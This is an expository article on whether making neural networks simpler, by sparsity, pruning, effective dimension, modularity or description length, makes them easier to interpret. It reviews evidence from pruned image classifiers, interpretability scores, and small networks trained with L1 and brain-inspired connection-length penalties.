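# Does making neural networks simpler by standard complexity measures make them easier to interpret?

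## What "simple" and "interpretable" mean for a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its weights and activations carry out. This is hard because modern networks have millions or billions of weights that nobody designs by hand. Researchers have long hoped that simpler networks might be easier to understand, since a network with fewer weights, fewer active neurons or fewer effective dimensions has fewer parts to examine.

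Researchers often optimise sparsity, the share of zeros, as a stand-in for human understanding. According to *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), they do this because a training procedure can count nonzero numbers and reduce them, but a person cannot judge at every step whether the network has become clearer. Whether the stand-in works depends on what "simple" and "interpretable" mean, and researchers measure each in several ways.

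### Networks, features and superposition

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input.

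Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Attention heads read from the stream and move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, work on one token at a time. Both add their results back to the stream. After layer $\ell$ the stream $h_\ell$ is therefore a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essence as

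$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself. Because the contributions add, a researcher can take the sum apart and study what each component put in.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quoted string". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also considered two other definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features. Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any chemical regularity that a network predicting protein structures may represent but no human has noticed yet.

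In real networks, a feature often has no neuron of its own. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one feature, but others are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of both cats and cars. From its activity alone, you can't tell which of the two the network has detected.

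The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the task requires three features. The network can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each neuron then helps represent more than one feature, and reading off one feature picks up some interference from the others. If the features rarely occur together, this interference rarely matters, so the network can represent the third feature with little added error.

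Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from this that the networks people train may be noisy simulations of much wider, sparser networks, in which every feature has its own neuron and few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea. If so, the readable version of a network is more complex than the network itself when measured by number of neurons, but simpler when measured by connections per neuron.

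The superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, and they cite work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. The features might lie at an angle to the neurons, or noise during training might spread one feature redundantly over many neurons.

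### Eight ways to be simple

The most familiar measure is the parameter count, the number of weights in the network. A layer that connects each of four neurons to each of four others has 16 weights. The L0 norm counts only the weights that aren't zero, so setting 12 of the 16 to zero lowers the L0 norm to four but leaves the parameter count at 16. A network with mostly zero weights is called weight-sparse. Researchers make networks sparse either by holding weights at zero during training or by pruning, which removes weights or whole units.

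Another measure of complexity is the number of units. A layer of 8 neurons is simpler by this measure than a layer of 800, regardless of their weights.

Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons or features are active on any one input. A layer of 1,000 neurons might have 8 active for one sentence and a different 8 for the next, while all its weights are nonzero. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through a few of many sub-networks, are a large-scale example. Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero, even though most are unused on a given input.

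Circuit sparsity means that few of the possible connections between features are present. If two consecutive layers each represent 100 features, there are 10,000 possible connections between them, but only 300 are present if each later feature depends on just three earlier ones. Weight sparsity produces circuit sparsity if we treat the neurons and the residual stream's individual channels as the features. Activation sparsity doesn't guarantee circuit sparsity, because features that rarely fire can still influence one another through thousands of small weights.

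The difference matters for the most widely used tool in the field, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a wide auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. For example, it might represent 768 activations with 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000. The SAE leaves the model unchanged and describes its activations sparsely on each input. The connections between features can still be dense, and some researchers add a separate penalty during the SAE's training to make them sparser.

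Effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, or in algebraic terms their rank. If one neuron always outputs the sum of two others, the activations of the three fill only a plane and have rank two. Activations in real networks seldom lie exactly in a plane, so researchers usually count the directions that hold most of the variation. Unlike activation sparsity, effective dimension is measured over many inputs together. The layer with 8 of its 1,000 neurons active for each input can still have rank 1,000 if different inputs activate different neurons.

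A neural network is degenerate when many parameter settings give the same, or nearly the same, function or loss (the training error). For example, a network that computes $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$ has two weights, but only their product matters. It returns $6x$ when $a=2$ and $b=3$, when $a=1$ and $b=6$, and for every other pair whose product is 6. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of degenerate models, measures degeneracy with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower around more degenerate solutions. Twice a suitably modified LLC gives the number of parameters that matter to the function, called the effective parameter count, which is one in this example.

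Modularity is the degree to which a network's weight graph splits into groups with few connections between them. For example, a network of ten neurons is highly modular if the neurons form two densely connected groups of five, joined by a single weight. Some researchers define modularity by function instead of wiring. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls a network modular if distinct parts of it do different things on different inputs. A network could meet this definition without any visible division in its weights.

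Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a description. It tries to put everything on one scale. Suppose a description of a layer's activations uses $L_0$ active features from a dictionary of $D$, and each feature's strength takes $B$ bits. Naming one feature out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the length by

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

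Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to GPT-2, a small language model, with $B=7$. An SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activations needs 5,376. A dictionary could instead hold one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but naming it would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, the result of multiplying the two terms that its formula adds.) This description is as sparse as possible, yet it takes more bits than the SAE's 65 active features. The comparison is rough because the SAE captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing, and none of the totals includes the dictionary itself.

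Description length also depends on what one describes. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish short descriptions of a network's activations, of the parameters it uses on an input, and of the computation it performs. Their method shortens the description of the parameters. They call this a proxy for describing the computation simply, and they know of no principled general measure of a computation's simplicity. The same computation can also have two correct descriptions of different lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model decides where to break a line of text, and describes the process both as many discrete features and as a single curved surface. The paper calls the added complexity of stopping at the discrete features a "complexity tax".

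### Two networks, opposite rankings

Measures on this list can disagree about which of two networks is simpler. For example, two networks might do the same job equally well, each with 20 inputs, one hidden layer and 20 outputs. The wide one has 1,000 hidden neurons, of which 10 are active on any given input. The narrow one has 50, all active on every input. Each hidden neuron has 40 weights, 20 coming in and 20 going out.

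| Measure | Wide network | Narrow network | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1,000 | 50 | Narrow |
| Weights | 40,000 | 2,000 | Narrow |
| Neurons active on one input | 10 | 50 | Wide |
| Bits to report one input's activations (at 7 bits per strength) | about 170 | 350 | Wide |

Someone who wants to label every neuron would prefer the narrow network, while someone tracing a single output would prefer the wide one because it has ten active neurons to examine instead of fifty. Small changes can alter the rankings again. If the wide network had 25 active neurons instead of ten, it would still be sparser, but reporting its activations would take about 424 bits, more than the narrow network needs.

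### Five ways to be interpretable

"Interpretable" also has more than one meaning. One long-standing test is whether a single unit matches a human concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran image classifiers on pictures in which people had outlined lamps, wheels, colours and hundreds of other things. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then divided the area these regions shared with a concept's outlines by the total area covered by either. A unit whose regions share 10 pixels with the lamps, out of 100 covered by either, scores 0.1 for "lamp". They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, although they found that other thresholds left the relative ordering of networks stable.

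They also showed that this test depends heavily on the choice of units. They randomly rotated a layer's 256 units, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones, and reversed the rotation before the next layer. The network's outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A rotation changes neither the number of units nor the rank of the activations, so neither measure can explain the drop.

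A second test measures how well a description of a unit predicts when it fires. A person or a language model studies inputs on which the unit fires and writes a description, such as "tokens that follow a single quotation mark". Someone then uses the description to predict when the unit will fire on sentences the describer never saw. This test needs no fixed list of concepts, so a unit can score well even if it tracks something missing from a catalogue like that of Bau and colleagues. The result depends on which inputs the describer studies. A neuron that fires strongly for cats and weakly for cars can look monosemantic to someone who sees only its strongest responses.

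Other researchers judge whole behaviours by the size of their circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and the connections between them that suffices for one behaviour, and a smaller circuit has fewer parts to understand. Researchers find circuits by ablation, which means replacing a node's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs and checking whether the behaviour survives. The choice between zero and the average can matter. If a neuron's output is always close to 5, later layers may rely on that constant, and replacing the output with zero removes the constant as well as any information the neuron carries about the current input. Circuit pruning searches for the smallest part of the network that still does the task, whereas ordinary pruning produces a smaller network for every task at once.

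Circuit sizes are comparable only when the nodes are of the same kind. Gao and colleagues count single neurons and channels as nodes and nonzero weights as connections. Their circuit for closing a quoted string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Other studies count whole attention heads as nodes, so a circuit of five heads may contain far more weights. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and some nodes in their circuits still respond to more than one thing.

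A small circuit can also be misleading, so researchers check its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation or circuit matches what the full network actually computes. They usually test whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary, meaning the behaviour fails when the circuit is ablated. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. For example, if a network picks the right closing quotation mark 90% of the time, the circuit alone is right 88% of the time, and the network without the circuit is right 50% of the time, then sufficiency is 0.88/0.90, or 0.98, and necessity is 1 − 0.50/0.90, or 0.44. Even a perfectly necessary circuit would score no higher than 0.44 on necessity here, because guessing between two marks already gives 50%.

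A decomposition can match a network's outputs without revealing how the network reaches them. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one that invents a separate component for every training input, each built to return the network's output on that input. It reproduces the network perfectly on the training data with only one component active at a time, but it amounts to a lookup table. They therefore propose a stricter test, in which removing any combination of the components deemed irrelevant must leave the output unchanged.

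The most demanding standard is prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this as the difference in how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with and without an explanation. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction when they saw that their circuit for counting brackets averages over the preceding text, and correctly inferred that very long lists would cause the model to make mistakes.

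How well someone can predict a network's behavior depends on the person as well as the network. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a simpler architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand a model, because understanding depends on cognitive rather than computational simplicity. A linear model, one of the simplest kinds, can be harder to understand than a deep network if its inputs are convoluted enough.

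### The question as a claim about pairs

"Simpler networks are easier to interpret" therefore covers many claims, one for each pair of a complexity measure C and an interpretability measure I. Each claim is that, among networks that do a task equally well, those that are simpler by C are also more interpretable by I. Eight measures of simplicity and five of interpretability make forty such claims. One is that networks with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits, and another is that networks whose activations have lower rank have more units that match human concepts. Evidence for one of these two claims does not settle whether the other is true.

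The condition about equal performance is essential because a network with every weight at zero is as simple as possible and easy to understand, but does nothing useful. Researchers may impose simplicity during training, cut down a finished network, or leave the network unchanged and simplify only its description. A claim that holds for one of these approaches may not hold for the others.

Some measures of simplicity and interpretability are partly linked by definition. If a circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between its nodes, a circuit with the same number of neurons will usually be smaller in a weight-sparse network. Two connected groups of ten neurons contribute 100 connections in a dense network and perhaps five in a sparse one. A smaller count is therefore weaker evidence of better understanding than, for example, more accurate predictions about new inputs would be.

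Theorists differ on how much they expect simplicity to help interpretability. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats the link between sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical representations and interpretability as a prior belief that may be false for a given model. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparser descriptions are always more interpretable, because sparse autoencoders pushed strongly towards sparsity start to split one sensible feature into many narrow ones. They suggest description length as a possible replacement for sparsity, but acknowledge that perhaps no proxy for interpretability is good enough.

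## Pruned image classifiers, judged one neuron at a time

Researchers have pruned neural networks since around 1990, mainly to save memory and computing time. Some also hoped that removing unnecessary weights would show how a network works. In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork tested their pruning method on three small benchmark tasks called the MONK's problems, reporting the results in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. They cut one network from 58 weights to 14, and it still classified every example correctly. The data for this task had been generated by logical rules, and they judged the pruned network simple enough for someone to recover those rules from it. They suggested that pruning might answer the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. Three decades later, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues,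 2023) described progress towards interpretability through pruning as limited.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested the idea on an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They considered three hypotheses:

- Pruning leaves interpretability unchanged until the network starts to lose accuracy.
- Pruning improves interpretability, because unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function underneath.
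- Pruning reduces interpretability, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its concepts into forms that are harder to detect.

### How Frankle and Bau pruned the network

The classifier was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. It is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of where the unit responds.

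Frankle and Bau used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. (They write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes. This is almost certainly a slip, because the procedure they cite removes the lowest.)

Magnitude is a crude guide to importance. Hassibi and Stork estimated how much the training error rises when weight $w_q$ is removed and the other weights adjust to compensate:

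$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its entry in $H^{-1}$ is 0.01, while another weight is 0.5 and its entry is 1. Removing the smaller weight raises the error by 0.5, and removing the larger one raises it by only 0.125. Magnitude pruning would remove the wrong one. But for ResNet-50 the full matrix $H$ would have hundreds of trillions of entries, whereas anyone can sort 25 million weights by size.

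Magnitude pruning therefore relies on retraining to repair the damage. Hassibi and Stork called it "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to make up for many wrong deletions. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, later had more success by pruning a small image classifier, resetting each surviving weight to its value from before training, and training again. Some of the pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy with less than 10–20% of its weights. The same pruned networks did much worse when given new random starting values, so the success depended on the starting values as well as on which connections survived.

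This procedure failed on deeper networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, fixed it by resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. They could remove 80% of ResNet-50's weights, reset the rest to their values from the sixth of 90 passes through the data, and retrain the network without losing accuracy.

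Frankle and Bau used this version. Each round of their experiment had four steps:

1. Train the network to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to their values from early in training.
4. Train again, then return to step 2.

Eight rounds leave $0.8^8$, or 16.8%, of the weights, and ten rounds leave 10.7%. Frankle and Bau chose rewinding because it lets a pruned network learn new representations suited to its smaller size, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the trained weights only slightly. Rewinding therefore allowed a fair test of the second hypothesis, that pruning improves interpretability.

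### The number of interpretable units barely changed

Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with network dissection, a test by Bau and colleagues that compares the image regions where a unit responds most strongly with regions that people have labelled with concepts. They counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeded 0.05, slightly stricter than the original cutoff of 0.04. They examined the 2,048 units in the network's last group of layers, where they expected to find concepts such as objects and scenes, and repeated the experiment with three random initialisations.

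In all three trials, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they matched held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained. Accuracy also matched the original network's until then. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy had fallen one percentage point, and it fell faster with further pruning. The number of interpretable units also fell, gradually at first. In the one trial that Frankle and Bau broke down by type of concept, objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. The researchers suggest that losing these concepts may be part of why accuracy fell, though the experiment can't separate cause from effect.

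These results support the first hypothesis. Removing weights that weren't needed for accuracy neither reduced nor increased the network's matches with human concepts.

Individual units changed more than the steady total suggests. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So of every 100 units labelled before pruning, roughly 56 would still have the right label afterwards. Because the total barely fell, other units must have started to match concepts. It is unclear how much of this turnover pruning caused, because retraining an unpruned network from the same early point might also change some labels, and Frankle and Bau report no such comparison.

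Some of the units that lost their label may now respond to equally clear concepts outside network dissection's catalogue of 1,197. The labels are also imperfect. Bau and colleagues had human raters check the automatic labels for another classifier. Among the units in its last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

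### A test without a list of concepts

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used a measure that needs no catalogue. They pruned GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, in three ways. Unstructured pruning removed individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removed whole units. A method they call connection sparsity removed some of a layer's input channels but kept all of its units. They retrained most of the pruned networks for about 50 passes through the data, and many came close to the original accuracy. With connection sparsity they removed 80% of the weights and still reached 70.5%, which is 0.2 points above the unpruned network.

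They measured interpretability with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS). Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, who developed the score, call it the Machine Interpretability Score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It automates a guessing game. A player sees some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then has to say which of two new images activates the unit strongly. The game is easy if the unit responds only to dog faces, and harder if it responds to several unrelated things.

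The automated version replaces the player with a program that compares how similar images look. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating examples, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of a new image $q$ to a set of examples. The program computes

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

for both new images, and its probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

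Here $q^+$ is the new image that strongly activates the unit, and $q^-$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results. If the two new images resemble the examples equally, $p$ is 0.5. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 such games.

Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between a unit's MIS and how often people guessed correctly, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. They also used the score to pick the units expected to be easiest and hardest from those not yet tested on people. The 236 people who were then tested on these units did better on the ones with high scores.

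Von Rad and Seuffert found a correlation of 0.092 between the MIS and the share of weights removed, which they describe as no significant relationship. Frankle and Bau also found that pruning had little effect on single units, though they used different networks, pruning methods and tests.

### High scores for networks that guess

Some networks that von Rad and Seuffert pruned but did not retrain had high scores even though they were right only about 0.1% of the time, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network could mainly distinguish colours. If a unit responds to anything red, a person can easily predict which images will activate it, but the unit is little help in telling a fire engine from a strawberry.

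Zimmermann and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a ResNet-50. Before any training, its average MIS was above chance, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to interpret. Across 835 vision models, they found that more accurate models tended to have lower scores.

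The MIS therefore measures how predictable a unit's response is, whether or not the unit contributes to correct decisions. The condition of equal accuracy is especially important because heavy pruning could raise a network's score by making the network worse, for example by leaving it with only crude colour detectors.

Von Rad and Seuffert found consistently low scores in GoogLeNet's final layer, which has one unit for each class. This is another odd result, because the images that most activate the "goldfish" unit should mostly show goldfish, which should make the guessing game easy. In the three pruned networks they checked, a unit's score had almost no correlation with how accurately the network recognised that unit's class. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers when they compared models, so we can't tell from their comparison whether these results are normal.

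Pruning had little room to raise GoogLeNet's MIS, because the model already had the highest average of the 835 models, whose averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The result is therefore better evidence that pruning did no great harm than that it can't help.

A correlation near zero could also occur if interpretability rises with light pruning and then falls with heavy pruning. Two later studies found similar patterns with other measures. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a decision and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the labelled object. Both this overlap and accuracy improved when they removed 15% of the weights from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and about 26% from ResNet-50. They found no such "sweet spot" for one of their two vision transformers.

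Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Removing 10–30% of the weights made heatmaps look sharper. They also split a layer's activations into concepts, each of which can involve many units, and inspected the concepts for parachutes. In the unpruned network, these were mostly bright canopies against clear skies. From 30% pruning onwards they became mixed with unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant, even though accuracy had barely changed (84.0% against 84.2%). This differs from Frankle and Bau's finding that concepts remain as long as accuracy does. But Suwal and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and describe only one of the ten classes, so their evidence is weaker than Frankle and Bau's counts over 2,048 units and three trials.

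### What a score for each unit leaves out

Unstructured pruning removes connections but keeps every unit. Network dissection and the MIS measure only when a unit responds, so neither detects a change in how the network computes that response. Suppose a wheel detector takes input from 1,000 units, and pruning cuts this to 100 without changing its responses. Both scores stay the same, but someone trying to work out how the network recognises wheels has a tenth as many connections to follow. The scores would also stay the same if the 100 remaining inputs were harder to understand than the original 1,000.

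Removing whole units could have a different effect. Frankle and Bau thought it might leave too little room for interpretable concepts, or might remove only useless units and so raise the share of interpretable ones. An experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that the number of units matters. They tripled the width of a classifier's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, with other changes to the layers after it, and found many more concept detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Von Rad and Seuffert removed whole units, but they report the average MIS, which can stay level even if a network loses many of its interpretable units along with the others.

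Neither study therefore tested the early hope that people could read a network's rules from its remaining connections. Hassibi and Stork's pruned network had 14 weights, few enough to draw on a page, while ResNet-50 still has more than four million when pruning starts to reduce its accuracy. Later work, including *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), did compare circuits as well as single units.

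## Small networks trained with penalties on their connections

Unlike ResNet-50, a small classifier can be drawn after pruning. In an informal experiment posted on a research forum, the experimenters pruned a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and drew every remaining step of its calculation. Their intuition was that removing weights simplifies the drawing but may not help methods that don't trace connections.

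The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 26,432 weights. Pruning left 539 weights, about 2%, and accuracy fell from over 95% to 90.5%. A drawing of the pruned network still had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, and the experimenters found it hard to learn anything from it. They then pruned only the second and third layers of weights. They left the first layer alone because its neurons connect directly to the pixels, so a picture can show all of a neuron's weights at once, however many there are. The new network kept 95% of its weights, reached 93.5% accuracy, and was easier to read than the one with 2%.

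The approach failed for a convolutional network, where a single weight can add many connections to the drawing. Even with only 187 weights left and accuracy down to 80%, the drawing for a single digit had 1,659 nodes.

Even a readable graph can contain puzzling units. Some of the first-layer pictures showed recognisable shapes, but others looked like random pixels. One commenter worked out how the network told a 7 from a 1. Two units that reacted to ink near the bottom edge of the image counted as evidence against a 1. This works because MNIST places each digit's centre of mass at the centre of the image. A 7 is top-heavy, so its tail reaches further down than the foot of a 1. The commenter used the graph to discover this, but also needed to know how the images were centred. The commenter doubted that people could make sense of such units as easily in data that isn't visual.

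### How a penalty removes weights

In these experiments, pruning came after training had already arranged the weights with no pressure to use few of them. A penalty applies that pressure during training, so the remaining weights can adjust as others shrink. The most common one is the L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the loss $L$:

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$, uses squared weights and affects small weights differently.

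Suppose the loss depends on a single weight as $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, so the best value without a penalty is $a$. With L1, the best value is exactly zero if $|a| \le \lambda$, and otherwise lies $\lambda$ closer to zero than $a$. With L2, it is $a/(1+2\lambda)$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, L1 turns a weight of 0.05 into 0 and a weight of 0.5 into 0.4. L2 turns them into about 0.042 and 0.417, so neither becomes zero.

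The difference comes from the slope of the penalty. L1 pushes a weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so a weight that barely helps the network ends up at zero. L2's force is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks.

L1 also shrinks useful weights, such as the one that went from 0.5 to 0.4, and this can reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues instead limited the number of nonzero weights directly when they trained sparse language models.

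### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

An L1 penalty makes a network sparse but doesn't group related neurons together, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the loss nor the penalty. In a brain, by contrast, longer connections use more energy and space. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) imitates this with Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which penalizes longer connections more.

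They give every neuron a position and charge each connection for its length:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|, \qquad d = |x - x'| + y_*.$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $x$ and $x'$ are the positions of the two connected neurons along their layers, and $y_*$ is the distance between layers. A similar term penalises biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. In some experiments the layers were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart, so the penalty per unit of weight was 0.1 for a connection straight to the next layer and about 2.1 for one across the full width. If the width is zero, all connections have the same length and the method reduces to plain L1.

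Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so it can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons far apart. Every 200 steps, BIMT therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each with others in its layer. It makes the swap that shortens the connections most. The neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network's outputs stay the same.

Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with plain L1 on a network trained to compute $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. L1 produced a fairly sparse network with no visible modules, while BIMT produced two parallel modules and a lower error. Training without any penalty gave a slightly lower error than BIMT.

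Part of BIMT's advantage is just a tidier drawing, because swapping neurons doesn't change the network's outputs. But when Liu and colleagues deleted the smallest weights from each network, the ones trained with the length penalty had lower errors than the L1 network with the same number of parameters left. So the penalty changed the computation as well as the layout. This comparison covers one toy problem, and Liu and colleagues judged the graphs by eye.

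They applied BIMT to eight tasks:

| Task | What the trained network showed | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no inputs in common | Two separate modules | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 |
| Three sums of squares | Three active neurons in one layer, one for each square | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 |
| Square root of a sum of two squares | A neuron that tracks the sum before the root | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 |
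| Separating two crescents of points | Six useful hidden neurons | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Addition modulo 59 | Three modules | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Combining reorderings of four objects | Nine active input neurons | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Inferring a slope from one example, with a transformer | Several neurons that jointly encode the slope | Loss 0.000072 | Loss 0.00018 |
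| Handwritten digits | Weights concentrated on the middle of the image | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

Liu and colleagues say that BIMT reduces performance modestly or not at all. The losses on the formulas remained small, but one rose about elevenfold, so the networks trained with and without BIMT did not always perform equally well.

For the simplest tasks, the researchers could write down what the network computed. A short formula described the crescent classifier, and deleting any one of the classifier's weights caused errors. In other cases, the graph showed which neurons mattered but not what those neurons represented. The transformer, for example, encoded the slope nonlinearly in pairs of neurons, not in any single neuron.

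The reordering task shows that a tidy graph can suggest too simple an explanation. The network had nine active input neurons, matching the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent reorderings of four objects. One neuron tracked whether a reordering was even or odd, a standard distinction in mathematics. But when Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the matrices to the neurons' nine values, the best fit left an error of 56% of the values' total squared size. They conjecture that the network combined several representations.

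The graphs also vary between training runs. In the addition task, changing the starting weights by about one part in a million noticeably altered the connections in the later layers, though the overall tree shape stayed the same. The details of an explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another.

Liu and colleagues left open whether BIMT would work on large models, but other sparsity penalties can. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) penalised the attention connections of already trained transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. The transformers kept about 0.4% of these connections and matched their original loss.

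### Measuring modularity from the weights

If a network splits into modules, someone can study one module at a time and then combine the results. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well networks split, without relying on anyone's eye. They treated the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of an edge. They then divided the neurons into 12 clusters $X_1, \ldots, X_{12}$ and computed the normalised cut, or n-cut:

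$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and the denominator is the sum, over the cluster's neurons, of the strengths of all edges at each neuron. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters. A lower n-cut means a more modular network.

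Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering because finding the best clusters would take too long. This method computes coordinates for each neuron from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

A sparse network can have a low n-cut just because it has few edges to cut. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut of each shuffled version. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions, both the arrangement and the sizes of its weights contribute to it.

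They trained small convolutional networks and MLPs, which here are complete networks instead of parts of a transformer. They then pruned 90% of the weights during further training. Some MLPs also had an L1 penalty or dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. For MNIST, the average n-cuts were as follows, with those of the shuffled networks in brackets:

| Network | Before pruning | After pruning |
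|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.88 (9.18) |
| MLP with dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 8.35 (9.25) |
| MLP with L1 penalty | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.06 (2.72) |
| Small convolutional network | 10.69 (10.67) | 10.46 (10.03) |

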